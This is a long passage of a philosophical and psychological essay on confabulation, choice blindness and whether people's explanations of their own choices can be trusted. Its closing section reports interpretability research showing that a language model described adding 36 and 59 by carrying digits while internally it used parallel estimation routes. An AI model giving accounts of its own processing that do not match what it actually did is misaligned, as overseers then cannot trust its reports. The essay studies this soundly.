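According to Carruthers, the students feel bad because they seem to have freely done something harmful, and they choose whichever answer makes it seem less harmful. He doubts that they are lying, because a deliberate lie should make them feel worse. He also doubts that they have changed their minds before they answer, because their beliefs do not change unless they get a chance to express an opinion. They might instead form the new opinion while answering, which would make the report true, but Carruthers thinks there is no plausible way for the question to cause this. The experiments at least show that people asked for their opinion do not always report the one they held an hour earlier.

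Carruthers also explains why people don't notice that they are interpreting themselves. When we listen to someone else, we know she may be lying or mistaken about herself, and if something seems odd we stop to consider what she really thinks. Carruthers suggests that the interpreting faculty contains a short cut, the rule that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it. When we interpret ourselves, this short cut prevents us from looking for alternatives, so our first interpretation feels like direct knowledge.

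None of this implies that self-reports are mostly false. Carruthers allows that people's reports of their own attitudes may be generally reliable, as vision is. He argues against the idea that people know their own thoughts in a special and authoritative way. Even on his theory, someone who hears her own silent speech has evidence that an observer lacks, so she may know her thoughts better than the observer could. That would be privileged access in the sense defined earlier, although Carruthers rejects the phrase. The greater accuracy of people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues is compatible with his view for the same reason.

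A commentator on Carruthers's essay adds that researchers would have to compare how often people are wrong about their own thoughts with how often they are wrong about other people's. Frequent mistakes about their own thoughts aren't enough to establish that people know them no better than they know other people's.

### Are people less sure when they confabulate?

The most direct objection to the argument is that its opening premise may be false. In *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) point out that nobody had asked confabulators whether they thought they were introspecting or interpreting. They also argue that confabulators often sound unsure. The explanation that Nisbett and Wilson quoted as typical, from the man who had built radios, began with "Gee, I don't really know". According to the psychologist Thalia Wheatley, people who have acted on a hypnotic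 suggestion usually say at first that they don't know why they did it.

Fiala and Nichols also describe a filmed test of a split-brain patient named Joe. The experimenters flashed a saw to his right hemisphere and a hammer to his left, and asked him to draw with his left hand what he had seen. He drew a saw. When Gazzaniga asked what he had seen, Joe said a hammer. When Gazzaniga asked why he had drawn a saw, Joe said he didn't know. P.S. gave an explanation for choosing the shovel, but Joe admitted ignorance in much the same situation, so losing access to a cause does not always make people confabulate.

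If confabulators were usually hesitant, listeners could use hesitation as a warning. Fiala and Nichols acknowledge that their examples are anecdotes and call for controlled studies. The photograph experiments are better evidence, and they do not support the idea that confabulators are usually hesitant. Raters found people equally certain after real and swapped choices, averaging 3.3 out of 5, and people hedged and paused about equally often in both cases.

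The two findings may be compatible. Fiala and Nichols contrast confabulation with quick, confident reports of what one currently thinks, whereas Johansson and colleagues compared explanations with each other. People may be fairly unsure whenever they explain a choice, whether or not the explanation is true. Hesitation would then help a listener distinguish explanations from reports of current thoughts, but the listener could not use it to judge whether the director was right about why she hired Tim.

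Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, found that confidence can even mislead. Their thirty participants watched a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and freely chose which to attend to. The two images pulsed in alternation, so a computer could estimate from each person's brain activity which one they were attending to more. The computer then displayed that image as feedback on three-quarters of trials and the other image on the rest. Participants reported which image they had attended to and how confident they were.

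After deceptive feedback, people who wrongly reported the image on the screen were more confident than people who correctly reported the other one. These confident errors occurred mainly when the brain signal was weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence about their decision with outside cues, and rely mainly on the cues when the internal evidence is poor.

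Errors by the computer could produce some of this pattern. It was right about 78% of the time when the researchers had told people which image to attend to. Even a participant who always knows and truthfully reports which image she attended to will be counted as confabulating if the computer makes a mistake on a trial meant to be deceptive. The computer then shows her the image she did attend to, and because this feedback agrees with her, she becomes more confident. When the computer is right, the feedback contradicts her, so she may report correctly but with less confidence. The computer is also most likely to make mistakes when the brain signal is weak. Sixteen participants completed an extra block without feedback, which let the researchers estimate how often reports and the computer disagree anyway, but nobody can tell which of them is wrong on a single trial.

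The conclusion is still plausible, because combining the two kinds of evidence is usually sensible. Suppose that in daily life people receive something other than what they chose once in 1,000 times. A participant looks at the photograph in her hand and it seems slightly unfamiliar, which is 50 times as likely if someone has swapped it as if nobody has. The odds that someone has swapped it are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 50 \approx 0.05,$$

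so the probability is only about 5%, and it is reasonable for her to assume that she chose this face. Now suppose that she has already caught one swap and thinks that one photograph in five may be wrong. The same slight unfamiliarity now gives odds of $\frac{1}{4}\times 50=12.5$, or a probability of about 93%. Johansson and colleagues did find that people became suspicious after they had noticed a swap, which is why they also calculated a detection rate that excluded all later trials.

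This is like the Bayesian explanation of why faint moving patterns look slow, in which a usually correct expectation counts for more when other evidence is weak. Once a participant wrongly believes that she chose the face in her hand, she explains a choice she never made.

People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected, with very high confidence, the outcome they wanted when they had reached it by an incorrect movement. A listener can therefore infer little from confidence alone. It would be more useful to know how clear the person's preference was and whether anything misleading happened afterwards.

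### Did people really fail to notice?

All of this assumes that people who accepted a swapped photograph did so sincerely. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many had noticed and said nothing. A participant might think she had pointed to the wrong photograph, or might not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. If so, when she explains why she likes it, she is being polite or defending a choice she knows she didn't intend, rather than confabulating.

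Grassi and colleagues ran the experiment on a computer, without a conjuring trick, and measured people's pupils, which widen when they are surprised. One group of 41 people chose between colour photographs, and another group of 23 chose between women's faces. In the first experiment, 8 of the 30 trials involved a swap, and participants looked for five seconds at the image they had supposedly chosen before explaining their choice. Afterwards, the researchers told them that some images had been swapped and asked them to identify which. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not people had mentioned the swap, and people often identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time.

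Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them. It is good evidence that some do, but wide pupils do not prove awareness of a swap, because the brain might register something unexpected without the person realising what it is. People who have just learned about the trick may also work out from memory which photographs were wrong, and then believe they noticed at the time. In the first experiment, only eleven people contributed pupil data from swaps they reported neither at the time nor afterwards, and these trials matter most for deciding whether anyone was really unaware. The finding also does not easily explain why so many participants in 2005 were sure they would notice such a swap and then showed surprise, and sometimes disbelief, when they learned what had happened.

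Other research suggests that people keep accurate information about their choices even when they do not use it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces and then to justify some of the ratings. Three of the ratings the researchers presented were false, each three points away from the real one on a ten-point scale. People failed to notice nearly 41% of the false ratings. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals, they gave the false rating only 3% of the time. Most could therefore have corrected the mistake if they had thought to check.

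Careful questioning may prompt people to check their explanations. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but gave participants expert guidance in describing how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected 80% of the swaps when they had this guidance. A general warning may help less. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that, in face identification, warnings helped people detect swaps sooner but not more often.

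Petitmengin's result is evidence against the idea that people never have access to what happened when they chose, but it doesn't show that their guided descriptions of why they chose were true. A long conversation about a choice may simply strengthen someone's memory of the face, which is enough to detect a swap. To test the reasons, researchers could guide people through choices between homes like those in the study by Morris and colleagues, and check whether this makes the weights they report giving each feature more accurate.

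How someone came to give an explanation matters to a listener. If an interviewer hands her the wrong photograph and asks her to defend choosing it, she has little reason to consult her memory. She is more likely to be talking about the choice she actually made if she has first described it in detail and had an easy chance to say that something was wrong.

### Do the errors fit a single process?

People who sometimes confabulate sincerely might still introspect on some occasions and interpret themselves on others. Carruthers cannot rule this out just by showing that people make errors. According to Andreotta's *Confabulation and Introspection*, Carruthers also claims that people's mistakes about their own attitudes follow a pattern, which he takes to show that people interpret themselves just as they interpret others. Andreotta accepts that people make these mistakes but argues that the pattern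 does not exist.

The results so far are mixed. The mistakes that participants and observers shared about the crisis-centre applicant fit a single process, but people choosing homes knew more about their own choices than observers did. After the photographs were swapped, some people mentioned features of the rejected face they were holding, and others mentioned features of the face they had originally chosen. People who relied only on the photograph in front of them could not have described the original face. But on Carruthers's account people can also interpret mental images, so a remembered image of that face would be enough to explain their answers.

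Carruthers reasonably challenges anyone who believes in two processes to say in advance when people introspect and when they interpret. Otherwise they can attribute every success to introspection and every failure to interpretation. One possible answer, from Ericsson and Simon's model, is that people can report recent thoughts they attended to and have to infer the rest. Carruthers objects that many confabulations concern ordinary thoughts to which people should have been attending. Choice blindness seems to be such a case, because participants had compared the two faces only seconds earlier. However, they were attending to the faces, not to how they were choosing, and they had no reason to check their memory against the photograph.

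Rebouillat and colleagues describe introspection as "neither a direct reading of internal variables nor a mere retrospective illusion". If they are right, it may be very hard to tell whether people use one process that draws on both internal and external evidence or combine the results of two processes. Under either theory, reports should be accurate when the internal evidence is strong and mistaken when it is weak and the outside cues are misleading. So someone deciding whether to believe an explanation would learn more from knowing what evidence the speaker had than from knowing how many processes she used.

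### The pressure to supply a reason

Poor evidence does not explain why people give a reason instead of saying they have none. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people think they ought to know the reasons for their attitudes and want to have met this obligation. If they had no such reason, this desire leads them to overrate any evidence suggesting they had one. For example, they might assume that sheerness was their reason for preferring some stockings because it is a good reason to prefer them.

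One of Keeling's examples comes from an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg. People rated how far they agreed with moral statements, and the experimenters then secretly reversed two of the statements. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own. Two people had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. After the reversal they argued the opposite, and one said that no one should have to get hurt. Keeling notices that they argued for the opinion rather than saying, for instance, that their parents had drummed it into them.

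Embarrassment in front of an experimenter cannot be the whole explanation. Keeling cites studies by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people confabulated about the reasons for their attitudes even though the experimenters had told them that nobody would read what they wrote.

Keeling also thinks that people are more likely to credit themselves with reasons than to credit others. In one experiment she describes, pairs of people took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one of each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. Those told they had done well thought more highly of the test. When the researchers explained that people tend to judge tests in this self-serving way, participants were more willing to believe it of their partner than of themselves. In a similar experiment, reading what the other person had been thinking hardly changed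 this, so the difference does not seem to arise only because people know more about their own thoughts.

If people use one faculty for themselves and others, this difference needs an explanation. But Keeling does not claim to refute the one-process view. She says her account is compatible with the idea that people infer their own reasons, since the desire could distort the inference. She also acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people falsely attribute reasons to themselves more readily than to others. Her theory mainly adds the prediction that people should be most likely to confabulate when a question presupposes that they had a reason but they had none, or only a weak one.

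This prediction may help explain an apparent conflict between the swap experiments. Johansson and colleagues varied how similar the two faces looked, which made no difference to how often people noticed a swap. Grassi and colleagues varied how much the two photographs differed in beauty, as rated by other people, which strongly affected the results. Two faces can look very different and still be almost equally attractive, so the strength of a person's preference may matter more than how easily she can tell the options apart.

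If so, we have more reason to doubt people's explanations when the options were nearly equal, however fluent and confident those explanations sound. Tim and Arya were nearly equal, and the director's colleagues would expect her to have had a good reason for preferring one of them. If Tim had been the only applicant with any experience, she could have given the same explanation, and it would have been much more likely to be true.

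## Ballot order: must errors be frequent to undermine trust?

When voters like candidates about equally, the order of names on the ballot can decide their vote. Doris writes in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018), a summary of his 2015 book, that the candidate listed first may gain several percentage points of the vote. He doubts that any voter thinks, "I'll vote for her because she's first on the ballot."

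The evidence for the ballot-order effect consists of vote totals and includes no self-explanations. It reveals a cause that voters would presumably never mention. Doris uses the effect in an argument that would make the overall error rate of self-explanations irrelevant. He thinks that if a hidden influence might be behind any given act, what matters is whether anyone can rule it out in that case, however often such influences occur.

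### What the vote totals show

Suppose officials print half the ballots with Anna's name above Ben's and half with Ben's above Anna's, then hand them out at random. Anna wins 51.5% of the vote where she is at the top and 48.5% where she is second. Let $p$ be the share of voters who would choose her only if she were at the top, and $q$ the share who would choose her only if she were second. Then

$$p-q=51.5\%-48.5\%=3\%.$$

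If being listed first never puts anyone off, $q$ is zero and the order decides 3% of votes. Of the people who voted for Anna when she was listed first, about 6% (3 in 51.5) did so because of her position. If all her voters said the order had made no difference to them, about 94% would be right.

The 3% figure is only a minimum for the share of voters swayed by ballot order. If a top place puts some voters off, they cancel out some of those it attracts, so more voters could be swayed without changing the difference in the totals. The totals would even fit an election in which order decided every vote, with 51.5% of people always choosing the first name and 48.5% always choosing the second. Nobody believes that, because of what we know about voters from other evidence, such as their loyalty to parties.

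We also can't tell from the totals which voters the order influenced, because each person votes once, on one version of the ballot. In a commentary on Doris, Fowers and colleagues propose a thought experiment that divides voters in the 2016 American presidential election into committed Trump voters, committed Clinton voters and the undecided. They expect the order to influence the undecided far more.

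Suppose that 90% of voters in the invented election are committed and split evenly, and that the order affects only the 10% who are undecided. Anna would then get 65% of the undecided vote when listed first and 35% when listed second. Of the undecided voters who chose her when she was listed first, about 46% (30 in 65) did so because of her position, compared with none of the committed voters. The average of 6% would therefore mislead anyone who applied it to either group.

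It is also unclear what the affected voters would get wrong. Doris imagines a voter who decides in the booth to help make the country great again and votes for "Candidate Creepy", though his place at the top of the ballot tipped her decision. If she says she voted for him because of his promise, her answer may be true but incomplete, since without the promise she might not have been close enough to voting for him for the order to matter. But if a friend asks why she chose Creepy rather than his rival, she needs to mention the order, and she can't because she doesn't know it affected her. The same explanation can therefore be incomplete as an answer to one question and wrong as an answer to another, so a researcher who counts errors has to decide which question people were answering.

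### Doris's argument

The order of the names is a defeater in Doris's sense, since voters would not accept it as a reason for their choice. He distinguishes defeaters from ordinary temptation. Someone who eats a doughnut against her better judgement knows why she ate it and can name a perfectly intelligible reason, which is that it tastes good. The order of the ballot bypasses the voter's judgement altogether. From this Doris builds an argument on behalf of a sceptic about responsibility:

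1. If a defeater produced an act, the act was not an exercise of morally responsible agency.
2. Nobody is justified in treating an act as such an exercise unless they can confidently rule out a defeater.
3. For any particular act, a defeater is a live possibility.
4. People generally cannot rule it out.
5. So nobody is ever justified in treating an act as an exercise of morally responsible agency.

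He counts a possibility as "live" only if relevant experts have examined it and a substantial number of them judge, on good evidence, that it is about as likely as its competitors. Being imaginable, as an evil demon is, isn't enough. He thinks the many experiments on hidden influences meet this condition, and that the argument would survive even if the ballot effect turned out not to exist.

The second step requires moral confidence. People reward, praise, blame and punish each other on the assumption that they are responsible for what they do. Doris says that someone is justified in doing this only if she would not be guilty of wrongdoing should good evidence of a defeater emerge later. He considers this demand reasonable because it doesn't require certainty.

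He insists that the argument doesn't need an estimate of how often defeaters occur, and he thinks nobody has one. Researchers observe little of what people do, and even less of it under controlled conditions, where they still may not know all the causes. To the objection that vote totals can't show which voters ballot order affected, he replies that this uncertainty "is the argument".

Most people would probably try to rule out a defeater by recalling what it was like to decide. Doris thinks this experience is untrustworthy. One patient who did not recognise that her arm was paralysed said that she had never been very ambidextrous, and later that she was sick of medical students prodding her and didn't want to use the arm. Healthy people also overestimate their control. Buyers let a computer choose the numbers on only 10 to 20% of lottery tickets, and one player explained that he trusted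 himself more. The patient is weak evidence about people without brain damage, and some lottery players may simply enjoy picking numbers. But the choice blindness experiments support Doris, since people sounded equally certain when they explained choices they had not made.

Doris rejects the sceptic's conclusion by denying that responsible agency requires accurate self-knowledge. On his theory, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, whether or not they know it does. If a man hurts a friend out of cruelty while believing he is just being honest, he is responsible for the cruelty. Doris defends responsibility while accepting that people are often wrong about themselves, so his defence does not help someone decide whether to believe a self-explanation. That person still has to deal with the second, third and fourth steps.

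### Can the argument do without a rate?

The third step contains at least a rough claim about frequency. Doris says that defeaters probably occur in everyday life often enough that each act has "some non-trivial chance" of involving one. If everyone knew that defeaters affected only one act in a billion, the chance would be trivial and the argument would fail.

However, he is right that we don't need to know the rate to have a reason for doubt. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that defeaters decide half of all choices, and a 70% chance that they decide only 1%. For a choice she knows nothing else about, the probability of a defeater is

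$$0.30\times0.50+0.70\times0.01=0.157,$$

or about 16%. Not knowing the rate has left her with a substantial doubt, even though she thinks the low rate is more likely. But she usually does know something else. If the voter has supported the same party for thirty years, the probability falls, and if she was still undecided in the booth, it rises. A defeater may be possible in every case without being equally worth worrying about in every case.

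How small the probability must be depends on what someone intends to do. Let $a$ be the harm of blaming a person who doesn't deserve it, $b$ the harm of failing to blame one who does, and $d$ the probability of a defeater. Blaming has the lower expected harm when

$$d\,a<(1-d)\,b,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d<\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If the two harms are equal, any probability of a defeater below 50% is low enough. Doris quotes the maxim that it is better to acquit 1,000 guilty people than to execute one innocent person. If that means executing an innocent person is 1,000 times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, the probability has to be below about 0.1%. A 6% chance of a defeater would then be no reason to withhold thanks from a kind friend, but it would be far too high for an execution.

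Doris doesn't state his standard in terms of expected harm, and some would say that punishing an innocent person wrongs her even if the odds favoured punishing her. Whether or not we judge by expected harm, a process that seldom errs can still be too risky to rely on for some purposes. If a colleague asks the director over lunch why she hired Tim, the colleague can reasonably believe her answer even if such answers are wrong one time in ten. But a tribunal deciding whether she discriminated against Arya should want more evidence than her sincere word.

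### Do small influences add up?

Many of the influences Doris has in mind have small effects. He replies that small effects matter in medicine. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.02, and the one between smoking and lung cancer within 25 years is 0.08. Yet doctors sensibly recommend aspirin to patients at risk and tell people not to smoke.

This is a good reason for officials to vary the order of names on ballots, but a weaker reason to doubt a particular voter's explanation of their choice. Similarly, a doctor can advise a thousand patients to take aspirin without being able to tell any one of them that it prevented a heart attack. Doris accepts that small average effects don't justify confident conclusions about individuals, but suggests that many arbitrary influences might together have a large effect on a single decision.

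If 69 influences each independently had a 1% chance of deciding a choice, the probability that none of them decided it would be $0.99^{69}$, or about half. This calculation assumes each influence either settles the choice by itself or does nothing. Real influences would more often push people slightly in one direction or the other, and partly cancel each other out.

Suppose 100 influences each push a voter one unit towards Anna or one unit towards Ben, at random. Most of these pushes cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only 10 units. If the voter already prefers Anna by 20 units, the influences will reverse her preference about 2% of the time, but if she prefers Anna by only 5 units, they will reverse it about 31% of the time. Many small influences could therefore rarely reverse firm preferences but often decide close ones. Influences that all push the same way would do more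 damage. For example, a bias against women might affect how an employer reads a candidate's CV, judges her interview and takes up her references.

In their commentary, *Getting by with a little help from our friends*, Enoch Lambert and Daniel Dennett make a similar objection from everyday experience. They ask why "goofy influences", if they are everywhere, don't drive people in every direction at once. Drivers predict what other drivers will do without knowing which billboards they have just passed or what is on their radios. Such things may occasionally make a difference, but the predictions are good enough that people stake their lives on them. This is strong evidence that common sense identifies many of the main causes of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about close choices, because a driver who stops at a red light was never undecided about stopping.

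Lambert and Dennett also explain why psychology might give a misleading impression of how much people know about themselves. Journals and colleagues may reward a psychologist for finding a small, surprising effect. Nobody runs an experiment to test whether people know that they prefer $1,000 to a pin prick, or praise to ridicule. Here the selection effect operates on a whole field rather than on a single set of experiments.

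But everyday life may have an opposite bias. Nobody asks a person why she took the $1,000 either. People tend to ask for an explanation when a choice was surprising, close or open to criticism, as the director's was. If so, the explanations they hear could be less accurate than the ones people would give if asked about every choice. Researchers could measure this by recording the "why" questions people ask in ordinary conversation, which would also help show how common the difficult kind is.

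### Are confabulations like visual illusions?

William Hirstein and Katrina Sifferd compare confabulations to visual illusions in *Grounding responsibility in something (more) solid*, another commentary on Doris. They say that cognitive scientists have catalogued perhaps hundreds of illusions, each exposing a flaw in the visual system, yet the vast majority of what people see in a day is accurate. Almost everyone has mistaken a stranger for a friend, but we recognise people correctly and without effort far more often. In their view, confabulations similarly reveal flaws in a system that is right most of the time.

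Hirstein and Sifferd add that there is "no absolute metric" for comparing how much people know about themselves with how much they don't. Researchers who spend their careers on examples of ignorance may therefore overestimate it. The errors may also be concentrated in a minority of people, or in one type of personality. Finally, they point out that people still rely on self-knowledge in everyday life. If Doris is right, people must be routinely mistaken about themselves, yet never notice and try to correct it.

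Hirstein and Sifferd think serious self-ignorance is fairly rare because it usually takes two errors. First, someone forms a mistaken impression. A man who has borrowed money from a friend might think he needn't repay it because the friend seems wealthy, when really he just wants to keep the money. Second, he fails to correct that impression. He could correct it by remembering his obligation, thinking again about the friend's finances or realising that he is being selfish. They think the first error is fairly common, but that failing to correct it is less common and being unable to correct it is rarer still.

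They attribute the correction to executive processes in the prefrontal cortex, which they say tend to become active only when enough is at stake. They therefore think it unfair to judge the system by experiments that involve only a few coins, such as those in which pictures of watching eyes nudge people into paying more honestly for office coffee.

Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows they are equal, even though one still looks longer. A confabulator believes the false account he gives, so he is more like someone who thinks the lines are unequal. A fair comparison would therefore be between how often people believe false self-explanations and how often they believe what an illusion suggests, rather than how often they experience one.

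The two-stage account works best for cases like the loan, because the man has the evidence he needs to correct himself. He knows that he promised to repay the money, and he can ask whether he would accept the same excuse from someone else. The voter has no comparable clue. The order of names doesn't feel like a pressure she has to resist, and there is nothing odd about preferring Creepy. Doris thinks people could probably disregard the order easily once someone pointed it out. But they have no occasion to, even in an election they care about.

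Hirstein and Sifferd give the example of a driver who knows he is colour-blind and so memorises the positions of the traffic lights. They argue that people are responsible for mistakes they have the capacity to correct. They may be right about responsibility even if people often leave such mistakes uncorrected. In the choice blindness experiments, for example, people could usually correct a false rating when asked to check, even if they had missed it at first.

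Their appeal to how rarely people notice errors is also weak, because many errors may go unnoticed. If people detected only one in ten of their false self-explanations, someone who caught herself in one a month would be giving ten a month. A person who misjudges the position of a cup soon finds out, but if the director is wrong about why she hired Tim, he may still do the job well, and nothing will make her reconsider. Collerton and Perry, who study hallucinations and also compare Doris's subject with vision, observe that vision is sparse and patchy but works well enough for everyday life. Self-explanations might also be useful without being accurate, by reassuring colleagues and keeping conversations going.

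If nobody can measure self-ignorance against self-knowledge, neither Doris's claim that people are "routinely mistaken" about the origins of their behaviour nor Hirstein and Sifferd's claim that serious mistakes are rare is justified. Vision scientists manage without a single measure of all seeing by testing judgements of length, speed or colour separately against instruments, and the study of choices between homes did something similar for the weights people give to attributes. The comparison with illusions is therefore a good reply to anyone who infers general unreliability from a list of errors, but Hirstein and Sifferd would need many more tests of this kind to show that self-explanation is as accurate as sight.

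### Would the same standard condemn vision?

Vision also errs in ways that people can't feel. Suppose Doris's second step applied to it, so that nobody could rely on a visual judgement without first ruling out every influence that might have distorted it, including unknown ones. A carpenter comparing two lines by eye in 1880 could not have ruled out the Müller-Lyer illusion, because Müller-Lyer didn't publish it until 1889. Nobody today can rule out undiscovered illusions either, so under this version of the standard, nobody could ever trust their eyes.

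Doris could answer that he asks only for moral confidence, and that we can easily have it in most visual judgements. The carpenter doesn't need a list of illusions, because he can measure the lines. If the measurement agrees with his eye, he has ruled out any illusion large enough to matter, whatever its cause. He could also skip the measurement if little depended on whether his eye was right.

A mushroom picker is in a more difficult position. Her eyesight may be excellent, and nearly all the mushrooms in the wood may be the edible kind she wants. But if a poisonous species looks just like it, she shouldn't judge by appearance that a mushroom is safe to eat. The standard then counts against using this visual judgement for this purpose, but she can still trust her eyes to find the path home.

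So a reasonable version of the standard still lets us trust most of what we see, because we can check it. The argument is strong against self-explanations mainly because they lack such checks, not just because hidden influences exist. It should be weaker where a check is available. For instance, researchers could use a person's choices in 100 comparisons between homes to estimate whether size really mattered to them.

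A single decision is harder to check afterwards, but people can sometimes exclude a defeater in advance. If the director worried that the order of the interviews might influence her, she could ask half of a hiring panel to meet Tim first and the other half to meet Arya first. Hechler and Kessler suggest that when several people judge the same thing, the accidental influences on each of them tend to cancel out. The effects of interview order should cancel out in this way once the panel has varied the order. A bias that most of the panel shared would not, and their agreement might even make them more confident that they were unbiased.

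### Mistakes about present experience

Hirstein and Sifferd could fall back on the claim that people are at least right about what they are currently experiencing. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make gross errors even about that, and even when they reflect at length in favourable conditions. His subject is different from Doris's. As Schwitzgebel points out, not knowing why you chose a pair of socks is quite different from being wrong about your visual experience as you look at them.

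One of his examples is the edge of vision. Most people he asks say they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of desk. But people detect shape and colour precisely only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Someone can test this by fixing her eyes on a point ahead and slowly bringing in from the side a playing card she hasn't looked at. She will have to move it almost to the centre before she can tell a jack from a queen.

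The card tests what she can see, but her experience might contain more detail than her eyes deliver at that moment. Schwitzgebel therefore also asks people to attend to their experience away from the point they are looking at. Most conclude, to their surprise, that only a tiny area is clear and that it moves as their eyes move. He suspects that they were wrong at first because they had looked straight at each object, found it clear, and assumed that everything was clear at once. If they were right the first time, careful reflection led them to a mistaken second judgement.

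In another example, professional philosophers at a 2002 seminar spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond any images, inner speech or feelings that accompany it. At the end, seventeen said it does and eight said it doesn't. If their experience was alike in this respect, at least eight of the 25, or 32%, were wrong about their own experience.

Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that people's experiences really differ this much, given how similar people are in their bodies and behaviour. He also considers whether reflecting on an experience might change it, so that everyone correctly reports what they find. But then someone who changed her mind about the edge of vision would have been right both times, and would have failed to notice that her experience had changed in between.

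These examples are persuasive evidence that sincere, patient people can be wrong about large features of their present experience. They give weaker support to Schwitzgebel's general verdict that such introspection is faulty "massively and pervasively". He grants that it would be hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or the experience of a bright red object in good light. He is right that relying only on these easy cases "rigs the game", but relying on questions that divide philosophers biases the result toward finding error.

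Schwitzgebel contrasts the seminar's disagreement about thought with how easily everyone could agree that there was a table in the room. A fairer comparison would use questions of similar difficulty. People agree that they are in pain about as readily as they agree about the table, and they might disagree a good deal if asked to judge by eye how many degrees of their view the table took up. Schwitzgebel also counts perplexity as a failure of introspection, whereas reliability, as defined at the start of this discussion, covers only the answers people give.

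Studies can also make introspection look worse than it is when they rely on memory. In surveys from the 1930s to the 1950s, when most films were in black and white, few people said that they dreamed in colour, while later surveys found that many did. People's dreams probably didn't change that much, so many of the answers were probably wrong. But people filling in a questionnaire about their dreams have to recall them, often long afterwards, and dreams are hard to remember.

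In another experiment, the psychologist Anthony Marcel asked people to report a slight brightening of a light by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes". On a single trial, they often reported it in one way and denied it in another. But the light was deliberately hard to detect, and how well people see a barely visible change is a poor measure of the accuracy of vision in general.

Schwitzgebel's cases help explain why people trust their introspection more than they should. He thinks they become overconfident because nobody ever corrects them about their own experience. He describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but concludes that she reads his face better than he reads his feelings. Self-explanations often go uncorrected too, since colleagues can see whom the director hired but not why.

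Evidence that people can be wrong about their present experience doesn't show that they are even worse at identifying the causes of their choices. Someone can know that she chose a flat for its size without being able to say whether the thought came to her in words, as an image or as neither. If the director misjudged how uneasy she felt about appointing Tim, we can infer little about the accuracy of her explanation for hiring him until someone tests whether the two kinds of mistake tend to occur together.

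## A language model's account of its addition and of its trained preferences

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large mathematical function. It produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each step, which together make up its internal state.

Researchers can look inside a language model as it makes a decision, replay the decision, or give the model a bias of known strength in advance. Nobody can do any of this with the director who chose Tim. Researchers can therefore check some of a model's self-explanations more directly than anyone has checked a person's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Even the people who trained a model therefore have to investigate to find out how it adds two numbers.

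### How one model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

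They found parallel routes inside the model. One estimated the size of the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together these results give the answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model's explanation was therefore partly right. It did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but it got the rest of the answer by estimating the total, not by carrying a 1 and adding the tens.

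The researchers could not determine this directly from the activations, because each artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions. They therefore trained a substitute model that imitates the original using parts that are easier to interpret, called features. One feature, for example, is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers traced how features affect each other and used this to diagram how the model produced an answer.

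Such a diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change features in the original and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. For example, the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram included an intermediate step that represented Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

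They tested the addition diagram in the same way. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route failed, but the estimate of the total stayed mostly intact. This is evidence against the schoolbook explanation, because in that method the tens depend on the carry from the ones, so disabling the ones should have disrupted the rest of the calculation.

With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the diagram is incomplete.

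The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model was completing an academic reference and had to work out the year from the journal's volume number. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that, in a range of other models, changing the neurons responsible for the ones digit changed only that digit of the answer.

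These interventions are a good test of how the model added, but they do not show how often models explain themselves wrongly. The researchers published one explanation of one sum. They report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". The question was also ambiguous in the same way as "why did you hire Tim?" Someone who asks how you got 95 may want working that shows the answer is correct, and the schoolbook method provides that.

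### Where the false explanation probably came from

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another. Training adjusted the model's weights until its answers were right, which happened to produce parallel routes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe carrying the 1, and nothing in this process would make its explanation match the routes.

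This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people explain themselves using shared theories about what usually causes what. We know more about the model's process, because researchers traced how it added, but we are still inferring where its explanation came from. A grounded report is caused by the state it describes, so changing the state changes the report. To test the model's account directly, researchers could disable the route that estimates the total and ask the model again how it added. If it still described carrying the 1, its account would not be grounded.

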